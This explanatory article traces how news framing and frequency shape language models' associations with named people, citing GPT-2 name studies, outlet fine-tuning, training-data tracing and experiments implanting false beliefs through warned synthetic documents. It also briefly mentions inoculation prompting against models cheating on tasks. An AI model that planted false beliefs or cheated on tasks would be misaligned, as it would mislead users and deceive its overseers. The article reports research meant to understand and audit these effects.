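# How News Coverage of Real People Shapes What AI Models Associate with Them

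## How a model comes to associate things with a person's name

Large language models are computer programs that write text, and they run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them on enormous collections of writing, including books, encyclopaedias, forums, computer code and a great deal of journalism. That writing names millions of people, and news stories make up most of what has been published about many of them. When a user types one of these people's names, the model tends to produce certain facts, topics and judgements, a tendency called an association. Some associations are true, such as the one between "Josh Allen" and the Buffalo Bills, the American football team he plays for. Others are unfair or false, and the same training process can produce both kinds.

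### Predicting the next word

Most associations form during pretraining, the first and largest training stage. Developers feed the model a passage, and it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this step across trillions of tokens. Whatever regularly surrounds a person's name in the text therefore becomes likely when the name appears again, without anyone entering information about that person.

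An invented person makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Lena Marbrook is a town councillor, and the press has published 100 sentences about her. Eighty concern an accusation that she took money from a builder, and twenty concern her work on bus routes. Say that each sentence starts with her name and that the model has only to forecast which subject follows, giving the accusation a probability q and the buses 1 − q. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came, so the average penalty over the 100 sentences is

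−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is 0.69 for a model that treats the two subjects as equally likely (q = 0.5) and 0.64 for one that nearly ignores the buses (q = 0.95). It is lowest, at 0.50, when 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.8, the accusation's share of the coverage. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) proves that, in general, this kind of training recovers the proportions of the published text, or the closest approximation that the model can represent.

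What a user reads then depends on how the program uses these probabilities to choose words. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, about 80 answers in 100 will bring up the accusation. If it always takes the most likely continuation, all 100 will, and none will mention the bus routes. Riis also considers what happens when machine-written text is published on the web and enters later training sets. Suppose people publish ten texts about Marbrook generated by random draws, each about either the accusation or the bus routes. The chance that none of them is about the bus routes is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

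None of this depends on whether Marbrook took the money, and all eighty sentences may go back to one anonymous letter. A more complete predictor would learn more than the topic. If most of the eighty sentences contain the word "alleged" or her denial, it would learn to produce those too, about as often as reporters did.

Researchers can measure how closely a real model resembles this table of counts. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of more than 1,400 snapshots of models, taken at different points in training, with three simple quantities: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words in a large body of text, and how close its meaning is to the words around it. Together these explained up to 98% of the variation in the predictions. But the test sentences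 had no capitalised word after the first, so they contained hardly any names, and the researchers note that neural models generalise, while a table only stores counts.

For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked mentions of people, places and organisations throughout English Wikipedia, including mentions by nickname or pronoun, and trained twelve small models on the annotated text. They then asked the models factual questions. The best predictor of a right answer was the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer. It was a better predictor than the number that mentioned the subject, the number that mentioned the answer, or the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

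They also tried to change the models' answers through the prompt, for instance by stating that the capital of France is Rome and then asking for the capital. This was least effective when the subject and the original answer had often appeared together. This suggests that a one-line correction in the question would be less likely to change a model's answer about Marbrook if the model had seen hundreds of passages about the accusation rather than a handful. However, the study used Wikipedia rather than news, and its largest model had a billion weights, far fewer than a commercial chatbot has.

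### What framing is, and what it is not

Journalism scholars call the choices that produce a lopsided hundred sentences "framing". Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gives the usual definition: to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote a certain definition of a problem, explanation of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. Salient here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Writers make a point salient by placing it prominently, repeating it, or tying it to familiar symbols, and what they leave out can matter as much as what they include. Entman adds that a journalist can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame, because a few opposing facts scattered through a story do not make a second reading equally available.

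Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, illustrate this with three news reports based on the same facts about a 2003 firefight in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News opened with American forces killing at least 54 Iraqis while fending off ambushes. The New York Times opened with commanders vowing that the killings would serve as a lesson, and with Iraqis disputing the number of dead. Al Jazeera's English site stressed that the commanders had no proof of their figure and that the only bodies at the hospital were civilians'.

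Even a choice of grammar can frame a story. In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) gave 2,402 people a news story about a police killing and varied only the sentence structure and whether the story mentioned a weapon. Some versions made the officer the subject of an active verb, some used the passive, some left the officer out, and some said only that the man died. When the story didn't mention a weapon, readers held the officer less responsible and wanted lighter penalties if the grammar obscured the officer's role, and the effect grew the more it was obscured. The effect was weaker when the story said the dead man was armed.

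Repetition and omission in news coverage directly affect a model that predicts words, because they change which words follow a name and how often. Front-page placement should matter only to the extent that it leads other writers to repeat the story.

How often the press covers someone is separate from how it covers them. The encyclopaedia article *Media bias* credits D'Alessio and Allen with a similar distinction between coverage bias, where some people are more visible than others, and statement bias, where the tone leans for or against them. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, isolated the effect of quantity. They trained small models from scratch and asked them, for example, whether France or Brazil is larger. France has about three times as many mentions in the training text, and early in training the models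 tended to choose whichever name they had met more often, whether or not it was the right answer. Evening out the number of mentions weakened this habit, so frequency was a cause of it. Further training also weakened the habit but did not remove it. By the same logic, a hundred wholly flattering sentences about Councillor Marbrook would probably lead a model to name Marbrook before colleagues the press ignored.

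Framing is also not the same as what the person did. If a court convicts Marbrook of taking the money, eighty sentences out of a hundred may be a fair account of her public career. But even accurate news is a poor sample of a person's life, because twenty years of running the buses on time produce few stories. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) describes this as reporting bias, in which people rarely write down the obvious, so unusual events take up far more text than their frequency warrants.

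A model can also make plain errors about a person, which differ from framing because framing can work entirely through true sentences. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three false dates. The paper shows mathematically that pretraining leads to some falsehoods even when every sentence in the training text is correct. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the researchers expect a freshly pretrained model to be wrong at least as often as the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, at least 20% of the model's answers about birthdays will be false. Models are therefore more likely to invent facts about people with very little coverage, while what they associate with heavily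 covered people depends more on what the coverage stressed.

### Where an association in an answer comes from

If a chatbot describes Marbrook as "controversial", the word may come from pretraining, as described above. There is evidence that one-sided news coverage can shift a model at this stage. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which traces state media in pretraining data, summarises an experiment in which further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. That result concerns a government and may not carry over to individuals.

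An association may also come from post-training, in which developers use examples, ratings and rules to shape how the finished model answers. They can teach it to decline questions about private individuals, or to mention a denial whenever it mentions an allegation. To test how much this stage contributes, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two pretrained models on each other's instruction data as well as their own, then measured 32 biases of judgement. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. These biases were general quirks of reasoning, unrelated to named people. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, found that instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, reduced the bias attached to politicians,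 companies and countries. Post-training seems to modify associations more often than it creates them, though the evidence for individuals is thin.

Retrieval is a third route. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and answer from the pages they find. A chatbot may then call someone "controversial" because of a headline that a search engine ranked first that morning, and it may stop doing so when the page disappears, whereas an association in the weights stays until someone retrains or edits the model. The framing of the retrieved news matters too. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four families of models on matched versions of Chinese news headlines and found that changing the headline shifted their judgements of how severe or misleading a story was. Models can detect some framing. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) tested three families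 on news edited to change the presentation but not the facts, and found that they identified the direction of a frame more accurately when it was strong than when it was subtle.

Finally, the word may come from the user's own prompt, as when someone asks about "the Marbrook scandal." Milder cues also affect what a model writes. Shwartz and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave "Trump" a 99.0% probability of following "Donald" when the opening mentioned a CNN report, and 34.1% when the sentence introduced a best friend.

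An outside investigator can test for some of these origins by turning off web search and rephrasing the question. To separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, the investigator needs access to the model from between the two stages, which companies seldom give for their commercial systems.

### Pictures and captions

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. In the common method, called diffusion, developers add random noise to a picture and train a network to remove it, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text. Training ties a name in the captions to a face, and also to the clothes, expressions, settings and companions that recur in the photographs. If most press photographs of Marbrook show her on the courthouse steps, a generated portrait of her may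 include columns in the background. Researchers have also found that some networks trained on captioned images contain single neurons that respond to one particular person.

### Deserved reputation or framing

A model that presents Marbrook mainly as a suspect has the same q of 0.8 whether she took the money and the press reported it in proportion, or the accusation was baseless and editors kept returning to it. We cannot tell these cases apart from the model's output, and reading the coverage does not fully settle the matter either. Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* describes political scientist Tim Groeling's work on what it calls the "unobserved population". Anyone can see which stories journalists ran, but it is much harder to find out which ones they passed over. Without the missing stories, there is no baseline for judging whether eighty in a hundred is excessive.

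To show that framing matters, a researcher has to hold the facts constant and vary the coverage. Moreno-Medina and colleagues could do this with readers because they wrote the story themselves. They couldn't do it with real television news, so they compared stories about police killings with stories about civilian killings that identified a suspect. They found language that obscured responsibility in 35.6% of the police stories and 28.8% of the civilian ones. The gap is informative, but it may partly reflect other differences between the two kinds of killing.

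The equivalent for a language model is to train copies of it on different accounts of the same person and compare what they produce. The closest existing experiments train a model such as GPT-2 further on different newspapers. A name-swap test, which changes only the name in a text, takes less computation. Elbouanani and colleagues use sentences whose content determines the correct answer. For example, if financial disclosures reveal that X kept undisclosed business ties, X has a conflict of interest, whoever X is. Any change in the model's judgement when the name changes therefore measures the entity prior, the part of the judgement that comes from the name alone. The researchers stress that their scores describe the model, not the people.

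Such a test can show that a person's reputation is affecting a decision that it has no bearing on, but not whether the person earned that reputation. That would require a second body of coverage in which the press treated the same conduct differently, which doesn't exist for a living person. Researchers who work with real names have to approximate it by comparing outlets with different leanings, or people with similar records whom the press treated differently.

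## GPT-2, first names and newspaper corpora

In 2020, Shwartz and colleagues ran an early test of how heavy news coverage affects what a model associates with a name. They studied first names because many people are called Hillary or Donald, but the press writes mostly about one Hillary and one Donald. If a model given only "Hillary" continues as though the name meant Hillary Clinton, then coverage of one woman has shaped how the model treats every other Hillary. As an example of the risk, the researchers suggested that a program screening job applications might reject a candidate called Donald because of the negative text associated with the name.

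Their models date from 2018 and 2019 and are far smaller than those of 2026, so the percentages are out of date. Newer models are still sensitive to names, however. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) put 1,319 politicians' names into the same 450 sentences and found that the sentiment judgements of all seven models varied with the name in all six languages.

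### Which surname comes next

Shwartz and colleagues compiled two lists, one of the people American news media discussed most in 2018 and one of influential people from the past thousand years. They gave eight models openings that ended in a person's first name and recorded whether each model's preferred continuation was that person's surname. The four openings were the name alone, a line about a new CNN report, a line about a newly published biography, and a line introducing a best friend.

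After the CNN line, GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's web-trained model, supplied the news figure's surname for 62.0% of the names. Transformer-XL, trained on Wikipedia, did so for 18.3%, and the original GPT, trained on fiction, for 7.0%.

| Model | Main training text | News figures, name alone (%) | News figures, CNN line (%) | News figures, average of four openings (%) | Historical figures, average of four openings (%) |
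|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Web | 22.5 | 63.4 | 38.0 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | Web | 50.7 | 62.0 | 44.7 | 33.6 |
| XLNet-large | Web | 11.3 | 40.8 | 21.5 | 18.7 |
| Transformer-XL | Wikipedia | 14.1 | 18.3 | 15.2 | 42.2 |
| GPT | Fiction | 0.0 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 17.2 |

The opening text influences which person a model associates with a first name. GPT-2 XL followed "Marco" with "Rubio" (98.1%) after the CNN line and with "Polo" (68.4%) after the biography line. It followed "Benjamin" with "Netanyahu" in the news context and "Franklin" in the biography context.

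With no context, the result depended heavily on how common the first name was. GPT-2 XL gave "Clinton" a probability of 80.9% after "Hillary", and "Sanders" 66.8% after "Bernie". After "Robert", the most likely continuation was the start of "Robert B. Reich", a former US labour secretary, at 2.1%. Yet Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, had more than three times as many media mentions as Sanders. Robert ranked third among names in the 1990 US census and Bernie 757th, so the probability after "Robert" was spread over many surnames. Donald ranked 15th, but Trump's 2.8 million mentions outweighed those of the other Donalds, and "Trump" followed the bare name at 70.8%. The test measures one person's share of the text about everybody with that first name.

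### "Donald is a"

A surname doesn't express a judgement, so the researchers also had each model complete the phrase "[name] is a" fifty times for each of several hundred common or newsworthy first names. They then removed the names and trained a simple classifier to tell which of two names had produced a text. For GPT-2 XL, the classifier scored 0.966 on texts for Bernie and 0.922 on texts for Donald, where 1 is perfect and the average was 0.549. Virginia and Irma also ranked high, presumably because many of their texts were about the state and the hurricane.

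The researchers measured the tone of the texts with a sentiment program trained on film reviews. In GPT-2 medium, the "Donald" texts had an average negativity of 0.629, the highest of any name, compared with 0.350 for the average name. In GPT-2 small, the most negative names were Bernie, Donald, Ryan and Hillary, in that order. Politicians' names were less prominent among the most negative in the models trained on fiction or Wikipedia.

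The ranking changes with the size of the model and the length of the texts. In GPT-2 XL the most negative name was Alice, at 0.620, ahead of Donald at 0.546. In GPT-2 large, Donald was not among the ten most negative names in 150-token texts but ranked first in 300-token texts. The score also rates the whole text, including parts about other people. GPT-2 small's most negative text for "Bernie" began with a progressive who wanted a $15 minimum wage, reproduced a news site's sharing buttons, and then described a Trump rally until the end. A high score for Bernie therefore means that Sanders's name led the model to produce unpleasant political news, which is a looser association than hostility to Sanders.

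### Swapping names in a question

Shwartz and colleagues then swapped names to test whether such associations could change an answer that the text already determined. They wrote 26 templates with slots for two names. In one, one person is technologically savvy and the other a Luddite, and the model must pick which is likelier to run a personal email server. The savvy person is the right answer whatever the names, but a model might choose "Hillary" just because Clinton's use of a private email server was heavily covered during her 2016 campaign. Some templates thus seem to have been built around particular news stories, so the results may overstate how often a name would matter in ordinary questions.

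The researchers swapped the two names and counted how often the answer changed. RoBERTa-large, a web-trained model further trained on the question-answering dataset SQuAD, changed its answer 9.8% of the time on average and 34.6% of the time for "Hillary". Extra training on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams, halved the figure for "Hillary" to 17.1% and lowered the average to 7.7%, with no loss on the main task. The researchers saw this as a hopeful sign that more training on other text can weaken such associations. However, on the five templates that the swap affected most, the rate rose slightly, from 31.2% to 33.8%.

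Training on a different kind of question-answering data had a much larger effect. After the same model trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles that use names generically, the average was 2.5%, and adding RACE lowered it to 0.2%. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that the model learned to ignore names by seeing many that refer to nobody in particular.

### What comparing corpora can prove

The researchers wrote that the type of training text, news or fiction, was probably at least part of the reason for the gap between 62.0% and 7.0%. The models also differ in architecture, size and amount of training text, so the gap cannot be attributed to news against fiction alone.

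The four sizes of GPT-2 learned from the same text, but given only a first name, the largest supplied the news figure's surname more than twice as often as the smallest. From smallest to largest, they did so for 22.5%, 33.8%, 43.7% and 50.7% of the names. XLNet-large, which also learned mostly from web text, scored 21 points below GPT-2 XL after the CNN line and about as far above the Wikipedia-trained model.

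The historical list provides better evidence for an effect of the corpus. Transformer-XL had the highest average of the eight models on historical people and one of the lowest on people in the news, whereas a weaker model should have done badly on both lists. It is hard to think of a design feature that would favour Galileo over a sitting senator, but an encyclopaedia's contents easily explain the pattern. This is evidence about who appears in a corpus, but it leaves open whether a newspaper's treatment of a person carries over to the model. To test that, a researcher needs to start from one model and change only the newspaper it is trained on.

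### One model, four news outlets

In *Characterizing Latent Perspectives of Media Houses Towards Public Figures*, Srivatsa and Srinivasa (2023) fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million weights, on articles from each of four news outlets. They collected between 27,000 and 53,000 articles per outlet, published from 2015 to 2021. They don't name the outlets or the public figures.

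Before training, the researchers replaced pronouns and partial names, such as "she" or a minister's surname, with the person's full name. This probably strengthened the associations. In a study of Wikipedia text, Gottesman and colleagues found that models were more often right about frequent facts when the passages explicitly named both the subject and the answer.

A second round of training taught each copy to write short descriptions. A program rewrote clauses from the articles in a fixed form, "X is described as" followed by something X had said or done. The researchers left ten people per outlet out of this round, then asked the copies to describe them. Those descriptions had to come from the articles themselves or from GPT-2's original training.

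A program scored each generated sentence by finding the most similar sentence in the same outlet's archive. It counted a success if the similarity was at least 0.6 out of 1 and both sentences were about the same person. With the opening "is described as having characteristics", the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.789 to 0.953 across the four outlets when the program searched the original articles. So the copies usually wrote sentences that resembled their own outlet's coverage of the right person. But these scores don't measure how much the outlets differ, because a bland sentence about a strong leader could match all four archives. The paper also gives no score for GPT-2 before fine-tuning.

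The only evidence for that is a set of chosen examples for three people. The descriptions of the first, a politician, differ sharply. One outlet's copy called him an "immature, perhaps naive, leader" and even "perhaps anti-national". Another's called him a true patriot and a man to trust, a third's called him a party loyalist, and the fourth's described a man at loggerheads with the party leadership who was fit to be prime minister. Three copies more or less agreed that the second person was a strong woman and a strong leader. Only two outlets appear for the third person, and both copies described a successful party figure, although one added a talent for stoking passions. Srivatsa and Srinivasa conclude that the top descriptions differ distinctly between outlets, but their examples clearly show this for only one of the three people. They ran no statistical test and did not train a second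 copy on the same outlet to see how much two runs differ by chance.

The paper does not discuss that its models apparently turned a reporter's question and a rival's accusation into plain descriptions. One copy of the model described a man as being under house arrest, but the closest sentence in the archive was a question asking whether he was. Another copy gave a politician characteristics such as "threatening" and "stoking violence", and the closest sentence reported that a prominent leader had likened him to a terrorist. The closest sentence may not be the true source, and the "is described as" exercise would itself encourage a model to drop the speaker. Still, attribution protects the people in news reports, and the scoring did not penalise its loss.

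There is firmer statistical evidence that a model can pick up an outlet's outlook, though on issues rather than people. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT, a Google model from 2018, on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR. They then compared the model's preferred answers to survey questions with the answers of people who named that outlet as their main news source. The correlation was 0.458, against 0.274 for BERT without this fine-tuning, though the margins of error overlap slightly.

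### Fox News and the New Yorker

Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, compared outlets directly, but they studied social groups, such as police officers and academics, rather than named people. They took 4,354 articles from each of the New Yorker, the Guardian, Reuters, Fox News and Breitbart, and fine-tuned five models on one outlet at a time, in a single pass over the articles. Then they had the models fill in the blank in sentences such as "Why are parents so ___?"

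Some words are likely in that blank whatever the group, so they ranked each word by

log(probability with the group named / probability with the group blanked out)

If a model gives "strict" a probability of 4% after "parents" and 1% when the group is hidden, the score is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4. A word that fits every group equally well scores zero. The same correction would also make sense for individuals. "Controversial" fits most politicians, so a high probability for it after one politician's name means little by itself.

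Training RoBERTa-base on articles from the New Yorker and from Fox News shifted its associations with the police in opposite directions. Its typical words for them included "cold", "unreliable", "deadly" and "inept" after the New Yorker articles, and "polite", "loyal", "cautious" and "exceptional" after the Fox News articles. Shifts in stereotypes were already visible after about a thousand articles. But the outlets' politics did not always predict the result. The version trained on Guardian articles associated some groups, including conservatives and academics, with stronger negative emotions than the Fox News version did.

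Both copies started from the same model, so the difference between them must come from the fine-tuning, most likely from the articles. This doesn't show that the two outlets framed the same events differently, because they may have covered different events. Choenni and colleagues warn that they looked closely at only a few interesting examples and that firm conclusions about the newspapers would need more thorough work.

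They also compared models before any fine-tuning, building an emotional profile of each group from the words a model produced and correlating the profiles across models. The highest correlation, between two models with the same training text, was only 0.44, and the small and large versions of a single model showed little or no correlation. Two models that learned from the same newspaper archive may thus form quite different associations. Later researchers have controlled the training text more closely by writing it themselves, in one case using false stories about the singer Ed Sheeran.

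### Tracing a statement to its documents

All these studies work forwards, from a chosen corpus to the model's output. Since 2025, researchers have also been able to work backwards for some models whose developers publish the entire training set.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The tool finds every stretch of words in an answer that appears verbatim somewhere in 3.2 billion training documents, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about four and a half seconds. If OLMo described Lena Marbrook, the invented councillor accused of taking a builder's money, a user could see which articles contained the same wording and whether they attributed it to anyone. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as the cause of the answer. A phrase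 may appear in a document that the model barely learned from, and an answer that paraphrases forty articles may match none of them.

Exact matching also misses many mentions of people, because reporters typically give a full name once and then write "she" or "the councillor". Gottesman and colleagues marked every such mention in Wikipedia and retrieved more correct passages than plain text searches did for 66% to 80% of the people, places and other subjects they tested. Adding nicknames to the text search made the results worse, because many nicknames refer to several things. At the greatest depth they checked, only 27% of the passages from one such search were about the right subject. Estimating how the press covers someone by searching for their name will therefore miss many sentences about them, and may include sentences about somebody else.

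*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) examined about 150,000 answers from 14 models and searched open training sets to trace where the errors came from. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the correct one was often in the training data.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) offers an explanation for one such case. A model asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020 answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Appearances of the phrase "computer scientist" overlapped about eight times as strongly with those of the wrong society as with those of the right one (0.0785 versus 0.0099). The model had apparently answered from Adve's profession. Someone who studied only the coverage of Adve would never find the source of the error. The less the press has written about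 a person, the more room there is for a model to rely on associations with their profession in this way.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined tracing with a training experiment in *State media control influences large language models*, which makes the tracing more informative. They searched CulturaX, a public web training set, for Chinese documents that shared long runs of words with news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese documents. The share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, including Xi Jinping, Deng Xiaoping and Mao Zedong. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded the official outlets would still have trained on most of the copies. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* extends this kind of search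 to state media in 114 languages.

Waight and colleagues then trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights, on three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets with the same mix of topics and dates, and random web pages. Matching topics and dates partly controls for the events covered, which neither Choenni and colleagues nor Srivatsa and Srinivasa could do. When asked questions in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The gap between scripted and unscripted news is the best evidence so far that the wording and emphasis of coverage, beyond its subject, can change what a model writes about political figures. However, the questions covered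 leaders, institutions and the political system together, and the researchers report no separate result from this experiment for any individual leader.

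## Training on stories marked as false: the Ed Sheeran experiment

Reporters often print an accusation next to a denial, and editors sometimes add a note to an old story saying it was wrong. Readers can use these caveats to discount the story, but a model can do so only if training connects the caveat with the claim. A 2026 experiment suggests that training often does not make this connection.

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents reporting the false story that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The documents repeatedly labelled the story as false, but the fine-tuned models answered questions as though it were true.

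### Six false claims and their warnings

The researchers made up six false claims. Besides the one about Sheeran, two others were that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming and that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. For each claim, they generated a varied set of documents that described it as true.

They then added warnings of two strengths. In the milder version, several sentences at the top and bottom of each document stated that the content was false and that nobody should believe it. The stronger version also had a reminder immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Documents with the stronger warnings averaged 1,684 tokens.

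The researchers then used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on machine-written documents as if they were extra pretraining text. Their main model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and they trained a separate copy for each claim. They also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a smaller Qwen model.

To score the models, the researchers wrote 50 questions per claim, of four types. These included open-ended questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, and questions that challenged the claim to detect models that were only repeating it. The belief rate is the share of answers that treated the claim as true. "Belief" here refers only to how a model answers.

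| What the model had seen | Belief rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the claim | 2.5 |
| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4 |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6 |
| Documents with warnings and the true facts, in training | 39.9 |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3 |
| Documents that deny the claim within the sentence, in training (two claims) | 0 and 7 |

The warnings lowered the belief rate by less than four points. Yet when the researchers put the same documents in the prompt, the model mostly rejected the claims, so it could process the warnings. Adding the true facts, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, helped more, but it worked least well for the more plausible claims.

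Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim largely prevented the effect. The researchers generated new documents that treated a claim as a myth, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". The 7% came from documents saying that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, was not a dentist. When asked an open question, the model denied that Holloway was a dentist, but it still tended to write "dentist" in a blank after his name. The documents had put the name and the word together often enough to link them. When the researchers stopped the model from learning to predict the words about dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%.

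Mayne and colleagues also tried labelling the claims as fiction or giving them a 3% chance of being true, but these caveats failed too. In the smaller Qwen model, the belief rate rose from 12.0% to above 97% with every caveat they tried.

### Why the warnings have so little effect

During training on a marked document, the model has to predict both the warnings and the sentences describing Sheeran's fictitious victory. It could do this while treating the story as false everywhere else. Mayne and colleagues tested whether training would produce a model that does so.

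The researchers trained the smaller Qwen model on heavily marked documents about the false Vesuvius eruption, along with 150 open-ended questions whose answers denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model denied the eruption, but it predicted unseen documents of the same kind as well as a model trained without the questions. Its average penalty per token fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as the other model's. When the researchers then removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the belief rate climbed quickly.

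So a model can learn the documents and reject the claim, but it gradually stops rejecting the claim unless something prevents this. The researchers attribute this to a built-in tendency, or inductive bias, to represent claims as true. They leave open where the tendency comes from, so this is only a partial explanation.

A later forum post, *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, treats the result as one case of a wider problem, in which a model learns something without tying it to the conditions that came with it. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that it may cheat on a task, hoping that it will not cheat later without that permission. This often works fairly well, which is puzzling if warnings about facts hardly work at all. One proposed explanation is that the added text limits how far a lesson spreads to related behaviour but does not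 stop the model from learning the lesson itself. If that conjecture is right, a warning might stop a model from treating a person in the news as generally dishonest while leaving the accusation itself intact. Vladimir Ivanov, a contributor to the same debate, also cautioned that the headline numbers are stronger than average. When Mayne and colleagues trained models on examples of bad behaviour marked as bad, the warnings prevented part of the harm.

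### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

The Sheeran result would matter less if the models had only learned to recite a sentence. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how thoroughly models absorb false facts from this kind of training. They typically used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens for each fact, such as the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual advice is 350°F). They checked whether a model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. By these tests, the training worked better than stating the fact in the prompt or editing the weights directly.

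The researchers told the model Qwen3-32B to think critically and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens, but its answers hardly changed, and it rarely switched sides partway through. Other models trained on English documents gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Asking a model to criticise its own answer exposed glaring falsehoods but was less effective for plausible ones.

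The effect of a disclaimer also depended on how plausible the claim was. Slocum and colleagues put a sentence at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This reduced belief in glaring falsehoods but had little or no effect on believable ones. Accusations that newspapers report are usually believable, so the second result is more relevant to people in the news.

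The researchers also rewrote the documents to attribute their claims to well-known institutions, fictional ones, or nobody, and this made no difference. Whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly mattered much more. This suggests that training may not give a court's finding extra weight just because it comes from a court. But the documents within each set agreed with one another, so the study did not test what happens when a respected source contradicts many others.

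A web search can override such training. When a simulated search returned a page contradicting the implanted fact, the model's belief in it dropped substantially. A page supporting the false fact was about as persuasive to a model without the training.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, November 2026) compared this kind of training with a new method that trains a single model to act on whatever fact its prompt contains. It tested how well each held up when a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. Training on documents about one fact at a time held up best.

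### An acquitted defendant

Suppose police arrest Owen Tarrask, an invented warehouse manager, on suspicion of burning down his warehouse. Newspapers publish 90 stories about the arrest, the charge and the trial. A jury then acquits him, and ten stories report the acquittal. A fair summary would be that Tarrask stood trial for arson and was acquitted.

Chatbots have wrongly called real people criminals, but the experiment's 88.6% result only partly supports the prediction that a model will call Tarrask an arsonist.

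The best-supported prediction is that the model will associate his name with the fire. All 100 stories mention both, including the ten that clear him, and the Holloway test showed that even a flat denial can leave a link between a name and a word.

The experiment is also relevant to old articles with notes added later. If a newspaper had declared Tarrask guilty in its own voice and later added "Mr Tarrask was acquitted" at the top, the page would have the same structure as the Sheeran documents. A model would probably learn the article much as if the note were missing. A note that also gave the real cause of the fire, such as faulty wiring, would resemble the corrections that lowered the belief rate to 39.9%. But an acquittal rarely comes with another explanation. The jury decides only that the prosecution has not proved its case, which gives a model no other answer to who started the fire.

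But most crime reporting looks different. "Police arrested Tarrask" is true before and after the verdict. "Prosecutors say Tarrask set the fire" has its caveat in the same sentence as the claim, as "did not win" does. Mayne and colleagues put their fiction labels and probabilities in separate sentences, so their results don't show how often a model would drop the words "prosecutors say". The GPT-2 copies that Srivatsa and Srinivasa trained on news did seem to drop who was speaking, but part of that training may have encouraged it.

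The weakest part of the forecast concerns the ten reports of the acquittal. A sentence such as "the jury found Tarrask not guilty" is the kind of denial that models learned well. One member of the research team recalled, without checking the figures, that when half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it in the sentence itself, belief in the more outlandish claims ended near zero. But Tarrask's coverage runs nine to one against him, and a manager burning down a warehouse is far more believable than a singer winning an Olympic sprint.

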